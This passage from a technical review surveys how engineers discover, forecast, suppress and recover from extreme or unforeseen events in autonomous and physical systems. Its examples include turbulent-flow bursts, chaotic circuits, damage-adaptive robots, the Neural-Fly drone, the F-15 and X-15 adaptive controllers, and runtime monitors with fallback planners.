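In 2022, a food delivery robot in Los Angeles drove through a crime scene after a cameraman lifted the police tape for it. A simulator could produce this event only if it included police tape and a bystander who wants to help the robot. In *AIC-Based Unforeseen Emergent Scenarios (Black Swan Events) Discovery Method for Autonomous Systems*, Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024) use the incident to motivate a method that relies on the designers' imagination rather than a simulator.

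Designers first break a system's task down into single interactions, each with a source, a target and an action. They then sort the interactions into three types. A source controls its target if it acts on it directly, influences it if it acts through something else, and "appreciates" it if it can only take it into account, as a drone does with the wind. Finally, the designers change each interaction in four ways and try to imagine a situation that fits:

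- They change its type. A collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot becomes one that controls the pilot, which suggests a pilot under stress who follows it blindly.
- They reverse its direction. Weather that affects an aircraft becomes an aircraft that affects the weather, which suggests a software fault or a cyberattack that corrupts the weather data.
- They change its effect between helpful, obstructive and neutral. The collision-avoidance system might restrict pilots so much near a busy airport that it delays landings.
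- They change all of these at once.

For their trial, Al-Shareefy and colleagues used a drone that patrols a railway line. An earlier analysis had found that local people might dazzle its camera with lasers, and had led to a requirement that the camera turn away from a laser and then back. The researchers broke this requirement into five interactions and applied the first kind of change to one of them. They changed "the camera detects the laser" to "the camera controls the laser", which led them to imagine a camera with a coated lens that reflects the beam.

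The researchers say the case study demonstrates the method's effectiveness, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A reflective lens is more a design idea than an unforeseen danger, and the danger it responds to was already on the list. The researchers applied the method themselves and report no comparison with other designers, with events that later happened, or with established techniques such as HAZOP, which applies guide words like "more", "less" and "late" to each part of a process. An experiment could give two groups of engineers the same drone, let only one group use the method, and count how many accidents from a set of unpublished reports each group anticipates.

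The method also produces four scenarios for every interaction, so a system with 1,000 interactions would have 4,000 scenarios. Without probabilities, designers can rank them only by judgement. Adaptive stress testing does rank its failures. Designers could combine the two methods by proposing a new object or fault and having the agent search for the most likely way it leads to harm.

Adding one element to a simulator can have a large benefit. With 50 kinds of object and fault, there are 19,600 combinations of three. A fifty-first kind adds 1,225, which a search can examine even if nobody has thought of them. Until someone adds that kind, the simulator cannot produce any of these combinations, however long the search runs.

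## Simulation and laboratory studies that act on a forecast of the event

Engineers can also use a simulator that produces extreme events to study how to prevent them. They look for a precursor, a measurable quantity that changes before the event, and test whether a controller that acts on it can stop the event. Researchers have done this with bursts in a simulated fluid and, in the laboratory, with a pair of electronic circuits.

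### A turbulent flow with sudden bursts

Farazmand and Sapsis (2019), in *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow*, simulated a fluid on a flat square, stirred by a steady force that pushes neighbouring bands of fluid in opposite directions. Friction inside the fluid turns its motion into heat at a rate called the energy dissipation. This rate mostly stays near its average but occasionally jumps several standard deviations above it.

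To trace these bursts, the researchers wrote the flow as a sum of wave patterns, or modes. One of them, the (1,0) mode, is a single wave across the whole square. The (0,4) mode has four waves from bottom to top, the same pattern as the stirring force. The dissipation is

$$D=\nu\sum_{k}|k|^2\,|\hat u(k)|^2,$$

where $\nu$ is the viscosity and $\hat u(k)$ the amplitude of mode $k$. The factor $|k|^2$ is 1 for the (1,0) mode and 16 for the (0,4) mode, so energy that moves from the first to the second dissipates 16 times as fast. Shortly before each burst, most of the energy in the (1,0) mode does exactly this. Farazmand and Sapsis did not know what sets off the transfer, but they didn't need to know in order to forecast it.

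Farazmand and Sapsis (2017) identified the precursor in *A variational approach to probing extreme events in turbulent dynamical systems*. They calculated which state of the fluid makes the energy supplied by the stirring force rise fastest. They considered only states with average dissipation, because the equations also allow states with very fast growth that the flow would almost never reach. The (1,0) mode dominated the state they found, and simulations confirmed that this mode weakens before a burst.

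They then used a long simulated record to compute the probability $P$ of a burst between one and two time units ahead, given the current amplitude of the (1,0) mode. They counted dissipation as extreme if it exceeded the mean by two standard deviations, which gives a threshold of $0.117+2\times0.038$, or about 0.19. $P$ is almost zero when the amplitude is above 0.5, about one half at 0.4, and almost one below 0.3. One time unit is about twice the time dissipation typically takes to rise from one to two standard deviations above the mean.

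The controller adds a damping force to the (0,4) mode:

$$\text{force}=-\frac{P}{\tau}\,\hat u(0,4),\qquad \tau=1.$$

At $P=0$ the controller applies no force. If nothing else acted on the mode, the force would shrink it within one time unit to 37% of its strength at $P=1$ and to 61% at $P=0.5$. One time unit is the shortest warning the forecast gives. Because this mode has the same pattern as the stirring force, the controller in effect briefly weakens the stirring.

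Farazmand and Sapsis tested the controller at four Reynolds numbers from 40 to 100. A higher Reynolds number means friction is weaker relative to the fluid's momentum, so the flow is more turbulent. In all four cases, the controller removed the heavy upper tail of the dissipation and hardly changed the distribution of ordinary values. The damping did not just postpone the bursts, because larger ones would then have appeared later in these long simulations.

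### A forecast compared with a reaction

They also tested triggering the same damping by the strength of the (0,4) mode, the one being damped, instead of the (1,0) mode. This controller is reactive because the (0,4) mode grows strong only as the burst begins. It suppressed some of the extreme events but did not remove the heavy tail.

This is a direct comparison of proactive and reactive control, with the same flow and the same kind of damping, but Farazmand and Sapsis describe the result in one sentence and give no figures. They also report no test of constant damping, a permanent margin that would need no forecast. A stronger damping force or a different threshold might have helped the reactive version.

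The bursts were also far from black swans, since the researchers knew the fluid's equations, had long records of earlier bursts, and could read the amplitude of every mode exactly. They suggest a laboratory version in which magnets drive a thin layer of conducting liquid and fast cameras measure its motion. But real layers have edges and some depth, so researchers would first have to check that bursts arise in them the same way.

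### Coupled electronic circuits

The first of these studies, *Predictability and suppression of extreme events in a chaotic system* (Cavalcante, Oriá and colleagues, 2013), was a physical experiment with two nearly identical chaotic circuits, in which tiny differences can grow quickly. The first circuit drives the second, which normally copies its voltages and current. Occasionally the second circuit diverges from the first in a burst, then matches it again.

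The largest bursts begin when the first circuit's voltages and current all come close to zero. The difference between the circuits then grows exponentially, at a rate of about 0.5 per time unit of 23.5 microseconds. It grows about sevenfold if the circuit stays near zero for four time units and about 55-fold if it stays for eight. A long stay near zero is therefore the precursor of a large burst.

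The controller pulled the second circuit towards the first whenever the first circuit's state fell below 0.5, on a scale that reaches about 4. The correction was 3% of the maximum and was active 1.5% of the time. It eliminated the largest bursts and left small and medium ones unchanged.

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.5 by experiment, to minimise false predictions. In their computer model of the same circuits, a threshold of 0.32 best reproduced the results, and the outcome was sensitive to the exact value. A controller tuned only in simulation might therefore have let some large bursts through.

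Zamora-Munt, Mirasso and Toral (2013), in *Suppression of deterministic and stochastic extreme desynchronization events using anticipated synchronization*, simulated these circuits and measured how much a forecast helps. Their forecast comes from a second pair of circuits, with state $y$, coupled to the original pair, with state $x$:

$$y'(t)=f(y(t))+C\,\big[x(t)-y(t-\tau)\big].$$

Here $f$ is the law that governs both pairs and $C$ is the strength of the coupling. The term in brackets pushes the second pair until its state a time $\tau$ ago matches the original pair's state now, so its present state matches the original's state a time $\tau$ ahead. The forecast worked up to about one time unit, or 25 microseconds, ahead and failed abruptly beyond that.

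They applied the same brief correction either when the forecast difference crossed a threshold or when the actual difference did. The forecast-based version suppressed almost all extreme bursts with corrections 30–40% smaller than the reactive version needed. When the reactive version used these smaller corrections, 30–40% of the extreme bursts remained. The forecast therefore mainly reduced the control effort needed in these circuits. As with the falling rod, stronger corrections could make up for a later start, but corrections that were too large made the results worse again.

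The advantage of forecast-based control also shrank as random noise in the circuits increased, because the noise made the forecast less accurate. Reactive control left about 40% of extreme bursts at every noise level tested, while forecast-based control left almost none at low noise and more as the noise grew.

### Dragon kings

Didier Sornette, a risk researcher at ETH Zurich and a co-author of the circuit experiment, calls events like the largest bursts "dragon kings", where "king" refers to their size and "dragon" to their unusual origin. He argues that many extreme events arise from mechanisms of their own, so people who understand these mechanisms can find precursors and sometimes prevent the events.

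The opposing view is that extreme events are impossible to forecast. It is based on power laws, which describe the sizes of many natural events. Under the power law in the circuits, for example, bursts around twice a given size have a quarter of the probability density. If one process produces events of every size, a small event that is about to become a large one may look like any other small event. Cavalcante and colleagues cite Taleb's *The Black Swan* and the work of physicist Per Bak, among others, for this view.

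Their own results support only part of Sornette's argument. In a record of nearly a million bursts, small and medium bursts followed a power law, while the largest formed a separate peak. But their derivation traces both the power law and the peak to the same unstable point near zero. The peak also contains about as many bursts as an unlimited power law would predict beyond that size. They infer that the largest bursts would have followed the power law if the circuit had not limited their size. The largest bursts were therefore predictable even though their origin was not wholly separate, which is a counterexample to the idea that events on a power law can't be forecast.

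It is much less clear how many real disasters have usable precursors. In their review *Extreme Events*, Farazmand and Sapsis (2018) note that extreme events often arise with little or no apparent warning, and that no reliable model can yet predict earthquakes. They discuss only systems with fixed rules, which excludes stock markets and social networks. In *Extreme events in dynamical systems and random walkers*, Nag Chowdhury, Ray and colleagues (2021) add that even knowing precisely how extreme events develop does not necessarily help to forecast them.

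Researchers can also mistake a coincidence for a precursor if they search for one only after the disaster. If they check 100 irrelevant quantities, and each has a 5% chance of behaving oddly beforehand, about five will look like warnings. Testing these apparent warnings on later events would expose the coincidences, which is easy in a circuit that produces frequent bursts but not for a disaster that has happened once.

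### Learned forecasts and controllers

Machine learning might find warnings without anyone working out the mechanism. *Using reservoir computer to predict and prevent extreme events* (Pyragas and Pyragas, 2020) uses a network with fixed random connections and trains only its output weights. The network takes in the observed signal, then forecasts further ahead by using each prediction as its next input. In a simulated pair of nerve cells, it forecast rare spikes at least six times as high as the usual oscillations, and small corrections made in advance prevented all of them. The method also worked on 101 simulated cells and on a model of coupled circuits. However, each correction disturbs the network's match with the system, and the match has to recover before the next event.

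In 2018, Farazmand and Sapsis wrote that "very little has been done" to mitigate extreme events in such systems. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) presents their precursor as a model of how to develop a tested warning from a mechanism. *The HydroGym Reinforcement Learning Platform for Fluid Dynamics* (2025) includes the same flow among its control problems, with a reward that penalises both high dissipation and extreme events. The platform also offers the opposite task of making the flow more turbulent, because bursts can help mix a fluid.

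Researchers have also applied learned control to physical turbulence. *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake* (2025) describes a controller for the wake behind a simplified car body in a wind tunnel. In *Reinforcement-learning control of turbulence transition in the modified Hasegawa-Wakatani system* (2026), a controller learned to calm a simulated plasma, a hot electrically charged gas, more efficiently than simple strategies with the same control budget. According to the plasma study, the main difficulty is the reward. In a chaotic system, the same policy can receive very different rewards in different runs, and most changes to a policy barely affect its reward unless the policy is already near the best one. Both studies deal with persistent turbulence. If a controller were trained for rare bursts, most of its training data would contain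 no burst, which is the problem Liu and Feng describe.

### The price of false alarms

For their turbulent flow, Farazmand and Sapsis report 0.85% false positives and 0.26% false negatives. These are shares of all predictions, as the full results from their 2017 study show:

| | Burst followed | No burst followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 5.60% | 0.85% |
| No alarm | 0.26% | 93.3% |

A burst followed in 5.86% of cases, and the forecast missed 4.4% of these. It gave a false alarm in 0.90% of the cases without a burst, and about 13% of all alarms were false. The roughly 100,000 predictions were not independent, because they were spaced 0.1 time units apart and each covered a window one unit long. Every burst therefore counts about ten times or more.

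The forecast became less accurate with more warning time or more turbulence. Raising the minimum warning from one time unit to two reduced the share of cases it caught from 95.6% to 82%, and beyond four units it had no predictive power. At a Reynolds number of 100 it caught only 72%, even with a lower threshold for what counted as extreme. The controller still removed the heavy tail there, probably because the (1,0) mode may keep weakening after a missed prediction, so the controller can respond a moment later.

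False alarms are a minor problem in this flow because bursts are common. If only one interval in 10,000 preceded an event and 0.85% of all intervals still produced a false alarm, there would be about 85 false alarms for every real event. The rate for quiet intervals alone, 0.90%, would give about 90. In either case, only about 1% of alarms would be real. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, because a forecast that never gave an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time.

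Whether 85 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the controller does in response. If each intervention costs $c$, a successful one prevents a loss $L$, and there are $F$ false alarms for each real one, acting on every alarm pays when

$$c<\frac{L}{F+1}.$$

With $F=85$ false alarms for each correct one, an intervention must do less than 1/86 of the harm it prevents. A car that slows down gently and loses 20 seconds each time would lose less than half an hour over 86 alarms, which is minor compared with a serious crash. But if more than about one in 85 unnecessary emergency stops on a motorway caused an equally serious crash, the controller would do more harm than good. Suspending robotaxis before a storm costs the operator hours of fares, so it requires a more reliable forecast than slowing down does. The same calculation applies to detectors of unfamiliar inputs, although these don't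 forecast a particular event.

A controller that scales its response to the probability of the event can also respond too weakly when the event is rare. If the chance of a burst after an alarm is only 1%, Farazmand and Sapsis's formula applies only 1% of the full damping, which is probably too little to stop one. For rare events, a designer would have to weight the probability by the size of the possible loss, and accept that almost all strong interventions will be unnecessary.

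The operator would also struggle to tell which interventions were unnecessary, because a prevented event looks the same as a false alarm. Farazmand and Sapsis could check by running the simulated flow twice from the same starting state, once with the controller and once without. With real cars or aircraft, an operator can estimate the false-alarm rate by recording alarms without acting on them, but this risks letting a real event happen.

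## Experiments in which robots and aircraft adapt after damage

Recovery from damage is easier to test than prevention. Researchers can deliberately break a robot's leg or lock part of an aircraft's tail in place, then repeat the same task with and without a new controller. But someone has to choose the damage, so the controller's designers may have been familiar with it for months, even if the controller has never encountered it before.

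### One controller for every fault, or a new one for each

A fault-tolerant controller keeps a system working after a component fails. *Fault-tolerant Control System Design and Analysis* (Jiang, 2003) distinguishes passive systems from active ones. A passive system has one fixed, robust controller designed with the possible faults in mind, so its fault tolerance is a permanent margin. An active system explicitly detects the fault and then changes the controller, either by switching to one computed earlier, which is a prepared fallback, or by computing a new one on the spot.

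*Fault-tolerant control systems* (Jiang and Yu, 2012) compares the two approaches. An example shows why neither is always better. Suppose a controller corrects an aircraft's tilt with strength $kb$, where $k$ is a gain set in software and $b$ is the effectiveness of the tail, equal to 1 when the tail is intact. Each correction arrives 0.1 seconds late. If $kb$ exceeds about 16 per second ($\pi/2$ divided by the delay), the corrections overshoot and the aircraft tilts back and forth by increasing amounts.

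The engineers set $k$ to 5 for the intact aircraft. If damage reduces $b$ to a quarter, a passive controller still works, but its corrections are a quarter as strong. An active controller can detect the damage and raise $k$ to 20, which restores the original strength. But if it mistakenly detects damage on an intact aircraft, $kb$ rises to 20 and the aircraft goes out of control.

The passive controller also has to suit every fault on the designers' list at once, so it tends to perform worse as the list grows. The active controller can fail because it misdiagnoses a fault or because nobody wrote a plan for that fault.

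### A robot that searches for a new gait

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues built a walking robot that adapts to damage without a diagnosis or a list of possible faults. It has six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers determine its gait by setting things such as how far each joint swings and when.

Before the robot walked, the researchers sorted its possible gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. With six legs, this gives $5^6$, or 15,625, types of gait. A program tried random gaits on a simulated, undamaged robot, then repeatedly altered one of the gaits it had found and kept the new version if it was the fastest of its type so far. After 40 million attempts, it had a map of about 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed.

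The robot starts a search when its performance drops by a set amount. It tries the most promising gait on the map, uses a camera to measure how far it has moved, and corrects the predicted speed of that gait and of similar ones. If gaits that rely on the middle left leg fail, for example, the robot lowers its predictions for other gaits that use this leg heavily. The search ends once a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed the robot still predicts for any gait. If that prediction were 0.23 metres per second, a gait measured at 0.21 metres per second would be good enough.

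The researchers ran 240 tests on the real robot, 40 in each of six conditions. They compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait in which the robot always keeps three legs on the ground. The table gives median speeds in metres per second.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by the search | Share of the best undamaged speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | 100% |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 75% |
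| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 69% |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 53% |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 | 94% |

When a leg was damaged or missing, the median search took 66 seconds and eight trials. Cully and colleagues say that their robots adapt in less than two minutes. Most of these searches were that fast, but about 5% took longer than 134 seconds. In two of the 240 tests, the robot reached the limit of 20 trials and used the best gait it had found.

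The standard gait is easy to beat after damage because it can't change. The same kind of search without the map is a more informative comparison. It searched directly among the 36 numbers and found no working gait, so the fast reaction depends on the earlier preparation. Computing one map took about two weeks on a multi-core computer and simulated more than six years of walking.

The method also worked on an eight-jointed robotic arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. The researchers tested 14 kinds of damage, such as a stuck joint, and the arm usually adapted in less than 30 seconds and fewer than ten trials.

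The damage was new to the controller because the map describes only an intact robot. But the researchers chose each kind of damage and could expect a robot with four or five good legs to walk somehow. The search also depends on parts that could break, such as the camera, without which the robot couldn't distinguish good gaits from bad ones. And the map must contain a gait that still works, which it wouldn't if the battery died.

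The robot could also safely fail eight times on a laboratory floor, and even flip over. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a successor method, reset-free trial and error, that plans several actions ahead and accounts for uncertainty about their outcomes. It still has to learn from what the damaged robot does. A flying drone may have only a fraction of a second before it can no longer recover, so it needs a controller that corrects itself in flight.

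### How an adaptive law works

An adaptive controller keeps an estimate of something unknown and revises it continuously. Suppose a drone meets a drag force $a\phi$, where $\phi$ is its airspeed and $a$ is an unknown coefficient that changes if a panel tears off. The controller uses its estimate, $\hat a$, to cancel the drag it expects. It then measures the part it failed to cancel, $e$, and updates the estimate:

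$$\hat a' = \gamma\,\phi\,e, \qquad e=\phi\,(a-\hat a).$$

Here $\hat a'$ is the rate at which the estimate changes, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the controller learns. If the drag is stronger than expected, $e$ is positive and the estimate rises. Once the estimate is correct, $e$ is zero and it stops changing. Combining the two formulas shows that the gap between $a$ and $\hat a$ shrinks at a rate of $\gamma\phi^2$. If this rate is 2 per second, about 5% of the gap remains after 1.5 seconds.

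The estimate converges only if the drone keeps moving through the air. Learning takes four times as long at half the airspeed, and the controller learns nothing while the drone hovers in still air. If there are several unknowns, the motion also has to vary. At a steady 10 metres per second, a force of 20 newtons could be drag of 2 newtons for each metre per second or a constant push of 20 newtons. The controller can't distinguish the two until the drone changes speed. At 5 metres per second, the drag would be 10 newtons, but a constant push would still be 20. Engineers call motion that is varied enough to separate the unknowns "persistent excitation".

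The formula must also describe the real force, the motors must be strong enough to cancel it, and the coefficient must change more slowly than the controller learns. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky prove in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* that an adaptive aircraft controller keeps its errors within bounds if the commands it follows vary slowly enough, which a pilot's commands may not do in an emergency.

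Designers can't solve these problems just by making the controller learn faster. If the error reaches the controller 0.1 seconds late, $\gamma\phi^2$ has the same limit of about 16 per second as the gain $kb$ in the earlier example. If a drone that learns safely at a rate of 5 per second doubled its airspeed, the rate would rise to 20 per second and exceed this limit.

### A drone in winds stronger than its training data

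In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) replaced the airspeed in such a law with the output of a neural network. They assumed that every wind pushes on a drone in the same basic patterns, and that only the strength of each pattern varies. The network learned the patterns beforehand, and in flight the controller adjusted only their strengths, 50 times a second on a computer the size of a credit card.

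The training data came from 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six constant winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. The researchers used a second network to predict the wind from the patterns, and trained the first network to make this prediction as hard as possible. This moved information about the particular wind from the patterns to the strengths, which the controller could revise.

The drone flew a figure of eight 2.5 metres wide in front of a wall of 1,296 fans, in winds up to twice as strong as those in the training data. O'Connell and colleagues compared Neural-Fly with a standard controller that corrects persistent errors slowly, and with two adaptive methods, INDI and L1, that estimate the unexplained force without a learned model. The table gives the drone's average distance from the intended path in centimetres.

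| Wind (m/s) | Standard | L1 | INDI | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 11.1 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 10.1 | 8.7 |
| Varying from 6.1 to 10.9 | 28.2 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly was the most accurate in every wind, but its advantage over INDI shrank from 54% in still air to 14% in the strongest wind, probably because the learned patterns fit less well far from the training data. The patterns transferred well between aircraft. When the researchers trained the network on a different drone, about half as heavy, the error in the strongest wind was 9.4 centimetres instead of 8.7.

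The 85-centimetre-wide drone also flew through gates 110 centimetres wide, in winds of at most 4.9 metres per second, which was within the range of the training data. The tightest clearance was about 10 centimetres, so an average error of 8.7 centimetres would have left very little room.

O'Connell and colleagues prove that the drone's position error shrinks exponentially to within a bound, which grows with the sensor noise, the speed at which the wind changes and the mismatch between the learned patterns and the real force. The proof doesn't require persistent excitation, because it guarantees that the drone stays near its path, not that its estimates are correct. In an unfamiliar condition, however, the mismatch is unknown beforehand, so nobody can say how near the path the drone will stay. The researchers also leave to future work how the controller behaves near the motors' limits, which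 matter most in an extreme wind.

The strongest winds were new to the network, but the researchers set the fans themselves, and these winds were only a stronger version of a familiar disturbance. The experiments did not include a broken propeller or ice on the frame, either of which could change the disturbance patterns as well as their strengths.

### An F-15 with a frozen tail surface

In 2006, NASA tested adaptation to a simulated failure on a heavily modified F-15 fighter with test pilots on board. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes how software held the left stabilator, one half of the horizontal tail, at a fixed angle. The stabilators control both pitch, which raises or lowers the nose, and roll. With the left one fixed, pulling the stick produced half the expected pitching force and rolled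 the aircraft faster than it pitched it.

The adaptive controller compared the aircraft's response with that of a model of an ideal aircraft in its software, then adjusted a set of weights to reduce the difference. Its learning rule resembles the drone's but has an extra term that pulls the weights back towards zero. The controller had no information about the cause of the errors and did not diagnose it, so it doesn't fit Jiang's definition of an active system, although it isn't passive either.

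Two pilots followed another aircraft in formation and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The table gives their ratings for holding a precise position. Pilot B sometimes rated pitch and roll separately.

| Left stabilator | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, with adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
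| Working | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Frozen at its normal angle | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 pitch, 7 roll |
| Frozen 2° away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 pitch, 7 roll |
| Frozen 4° away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 pitch, 4 roll |

Pilot A rated the first failure 5 and, on a later date, 3, both times without adaptation. The pilots had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, partly by moving the stick diagonally without realising it. Because they had adapted themselves, the software had little left to improve. A test in which the pilot has practised the failure may therefore understate how much the software could help a pilot who is surprised by it.

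In one of Pilot A's flights, the software reduced the unwanted roll caused by pitch commands by about 30%, and he found the aircraft less sluggish. But in two of Pilot B's flights, the aircraft began to roll back and forth as his corrections and its responses fed into each other, an effect called pilot-induced oscillation.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced this oscillation to two settings in the software. One weight had fed roll commands into the pitch control, which reduced unwanted pitching but distorted the roll response. Another weight could have corrected the distortion, but it barely changed. To stop the controller from learning from trivial errors, engineers had set it to ignore any error smaller than 120% of those in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. The roll errors stayed below this threshold even during the oscillation. A lower threshold would have let the controller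 respond but also made it more sensitive to harmless errors.

In a second series of flights, NASA made the F-15 less stable instead. One reason was a 1984 crash in which an aircraft's wings changed sweep without a matching transfer of fuel, and the aircraft lost more stability than its control system could handle. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the phase margin, which measures how much further the corrections could lag behind the motion before the aircraft became unstable. At the most severe setting that pilots had flown with adaptation, the margin was 17° without adaptation and 46° with it.

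This overstates the extra time available because the adapted controller also reacted faster, and a faster controller tolerates less delay for the same phase margin. Dividing each margin by the frequency at which NASA measured it gives a tolerable delay of about 0.15 seconds without adaptation and 0.21 seconds with it.

The weights also kept changing when a pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, and the gain kept rising. The aircraft then followed the ideal model more closely, but the margin at high frequencies shrank, and Bosworth warns that the controller could eventually have started to shake the airframe. The controller measured only its tracking error, which gave it no signal to stop before oscillations began.

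In the F-15 tests, the engineers and pilots knew about the failures, but the software had no information about them. The engineers increased the instability in small steps, and pilots flew each step without adaptation before flying it with adaptation.

### Tests beyond the stall

Engineers can take larger risks in flight tests when no pilot is on board. The University of Illinois paper *AirSTAR* describes a remotely piloted, twin-turbine scale model of an airliner that NASA built to imitate failures and dangerous flight conditions. Nine controllers did well enough in simulation to qualify for flight tests on it. The pilots cleared only one, an L1 controller, for flying at and beyond the stall, where the wings lose much of their lift.

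According to the University of Illinois' *Applications in Flight Control*, the L1 controller kept the aircraft safe and predictable after component failures and reduced the pilot's workload. The university's engineers helped design the controller, so this isn't an independent assessment. Gregory, Xargay and colleagues extended the flights to offset landings, in which the pilot has to correct a misaligned approach (*Flight Test of L1 Adaptive Control Law*).

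A fixed controller with a good margin might also cope with many of these failures, so testing an adaptive controller alone doesn't show how much the adaptation helped. Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky made the comparison in *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, flying the same aircraft with a robust fixed controller alone and with an adaptive part added.

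Engineers later tested L1 on a crewed Learjet. After two days of tests above 10,000 feet, the crew made eight touch-and-go landings with the controller on, some with simulated failures. Success on these aircraft doesn't guarantee success on others. In the strongest wind that O'Connell and colleagues tested, L1 was hardly better than the standard controller, though they had implemented L1 themselves to compare it with their own method.

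### The X-15 accident

The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that first flew in 1959, climbed to the edge of space. Control surfaces have little effect in such thin air, so the controller needs a high gain there and a much lower one in the thicker air below. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, that adjusted the gain. It kept the gain as high as possible and lowered it when the control surfaces began to oscillate.

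On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance impaired the controls during the climb. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the aircraft was then diving and pitching rapidly up and down. The MH-96 did not lower its gain as the air thickened, and the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

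In the damaged-tail example, the danger arises when the tail recovers. A gain of 20 is suitable when the tail is only a quarter as effective as usual. If the tail regains its full effect and the gain stays at 20, the corrections exceed the limit of 16 and the oscillation grows. The MH-96 was only one of several causes of the accident, but it failed at the task engineers had installed it to do.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky consider the programme largely a success apart from this flight. They reproduced the aircraft's behaviour with a detailed simulation of the X-15 and the MH-96, and used later stability theory to design a replacement for the MH-96 that they call provably correct. The proof provides a stability guarantee that the MH-96 lacked, but only under certain assumptions about the aircraft and the disturbance.

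Nobody had chosen the failure that Adams faced in advance or worked up to it in small steps in flight. Dydek and colleagues designed their controller knowing how his flight had ended, so their simulation tests it on an event that was by then at most a grey swan.

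## Experiments that detect unfamiliar conditions and fall back

The X-15's adaptive controller kept its gain high even when this had become dangerous. One way to protect against a controller that goes wrong is to combine a runtime monitor, a rule for when to intervene, and a prepared fallback that then takes over.

### A simple controller in reserve

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed such a chain, called the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. The system normally runs on a complex controller that nobody can fully verify. Engineers add a simple controller that they can verify, and work out the set of states from which it can recover the system. The monitor switches to the simple controller before the system leaves this set, so faults in the complex controller can't cause a failure.

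Suppose a learned controller balances the falling rod, and the fallback is to push against the lean at full strength. With the earlier numbers, this fallback works up to a tilt of 0.6 in any draught of up to 0.4. A monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds has to switch earlier, at a tilt of about 0.41, because between two checks the learned controller might push the wrong way at full strength while the draught pushes in the same direction. The tilt would then grow at a rate of $x + 1 + 0.4$ and reach 0.6 in 0.1 seconds. If the monitor checks only every 0.2 seconds, it has to switch at about 0.24.

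All this requires the monitor to know the tilt. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) point out in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* that existing safety filters, which work on a similar principle, assume either perfect knowledge of the state or an estimate of known accuracy. A robot that uses a neural network to estimate its position from camera images has neither if the images are unlike the network's training data, so its monitor also has to check whether the images are familiar enough for the estimate to be trusted.

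### Scoring an unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each input is. Some detectors use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then restore it. It restores strange images worse than familiar ones, so the restoration error can serve as the score.

Others compare the input with stored examples. In Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, a language model turns a description of the scene into a vector $e$, a list of numbers that points in a similar direction for descriptions with similar meanings. The simplest score uses the stored vector $e_i$ closest in direction:

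$$s(e) = -\max_i \frac{e_i\cdot e}{\|e_i\|\,\|e\|}.$$

A scene with an exact match in the store scores −1. If the best match is only 0.6, the score is −0.6, and the higher score means the scene is more unusual.

The researchers set the threshold by scoring each stored example against all the others and taking the 95th percentile of the scores. About 5% of ordinary scenes therefore raise a false alarm. A robot that checks ten times a second would have one every two seconds on average, although they would come in clusters because successive images are similar. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more subtle anomalies.

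Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag some safe scenes and miss some dangerous ones. In simulated driving, a detector that compared camera images directly with stored images flagged 5% of ordinary scenes when the stored images included the routes being driven. After the researchers removed those routes, it flagged 57%, mostly because the scenery was new. A camera-based detector could also miss black ice, which may look like wet asphalt, and worn brakes, which don't change the image.

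Detectors that work on descriptions also depend on the software that describes the scene. The best text-based detector classified 94% of the driving scenes correctly when given perfect descriptions, but at best 70% when the descriptions came from a real object detector. The object detector had been trained on realistic photographs, and it tended to label the simulator's ordinary stop signs as pictures of stop signs. This made them hard to distinguish from one of the anomalies, a stop sign on a billboard.

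### A fallback planned before the alarm

A robot must still be able to carry out its fallback when the alarm sounds, and Sinha and colleagues designed their 2023 planner to ensure this. Engineers first define a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot stays safe without its camera, such as standing still in a field. At every step, the planner computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that ends in the recovery set and uses only the sensors that still work if vision fails. Both plans start with the same command, so the robot can still follow the fallback if the alarm comes one step later.

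In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road without landing on it. The planner slowed the drone and made sure it could still land on the near side until there was a known path to land on the far side. With a simpler planner that looked for a fallback only after the camera failed, the drone crash-landed in the road.

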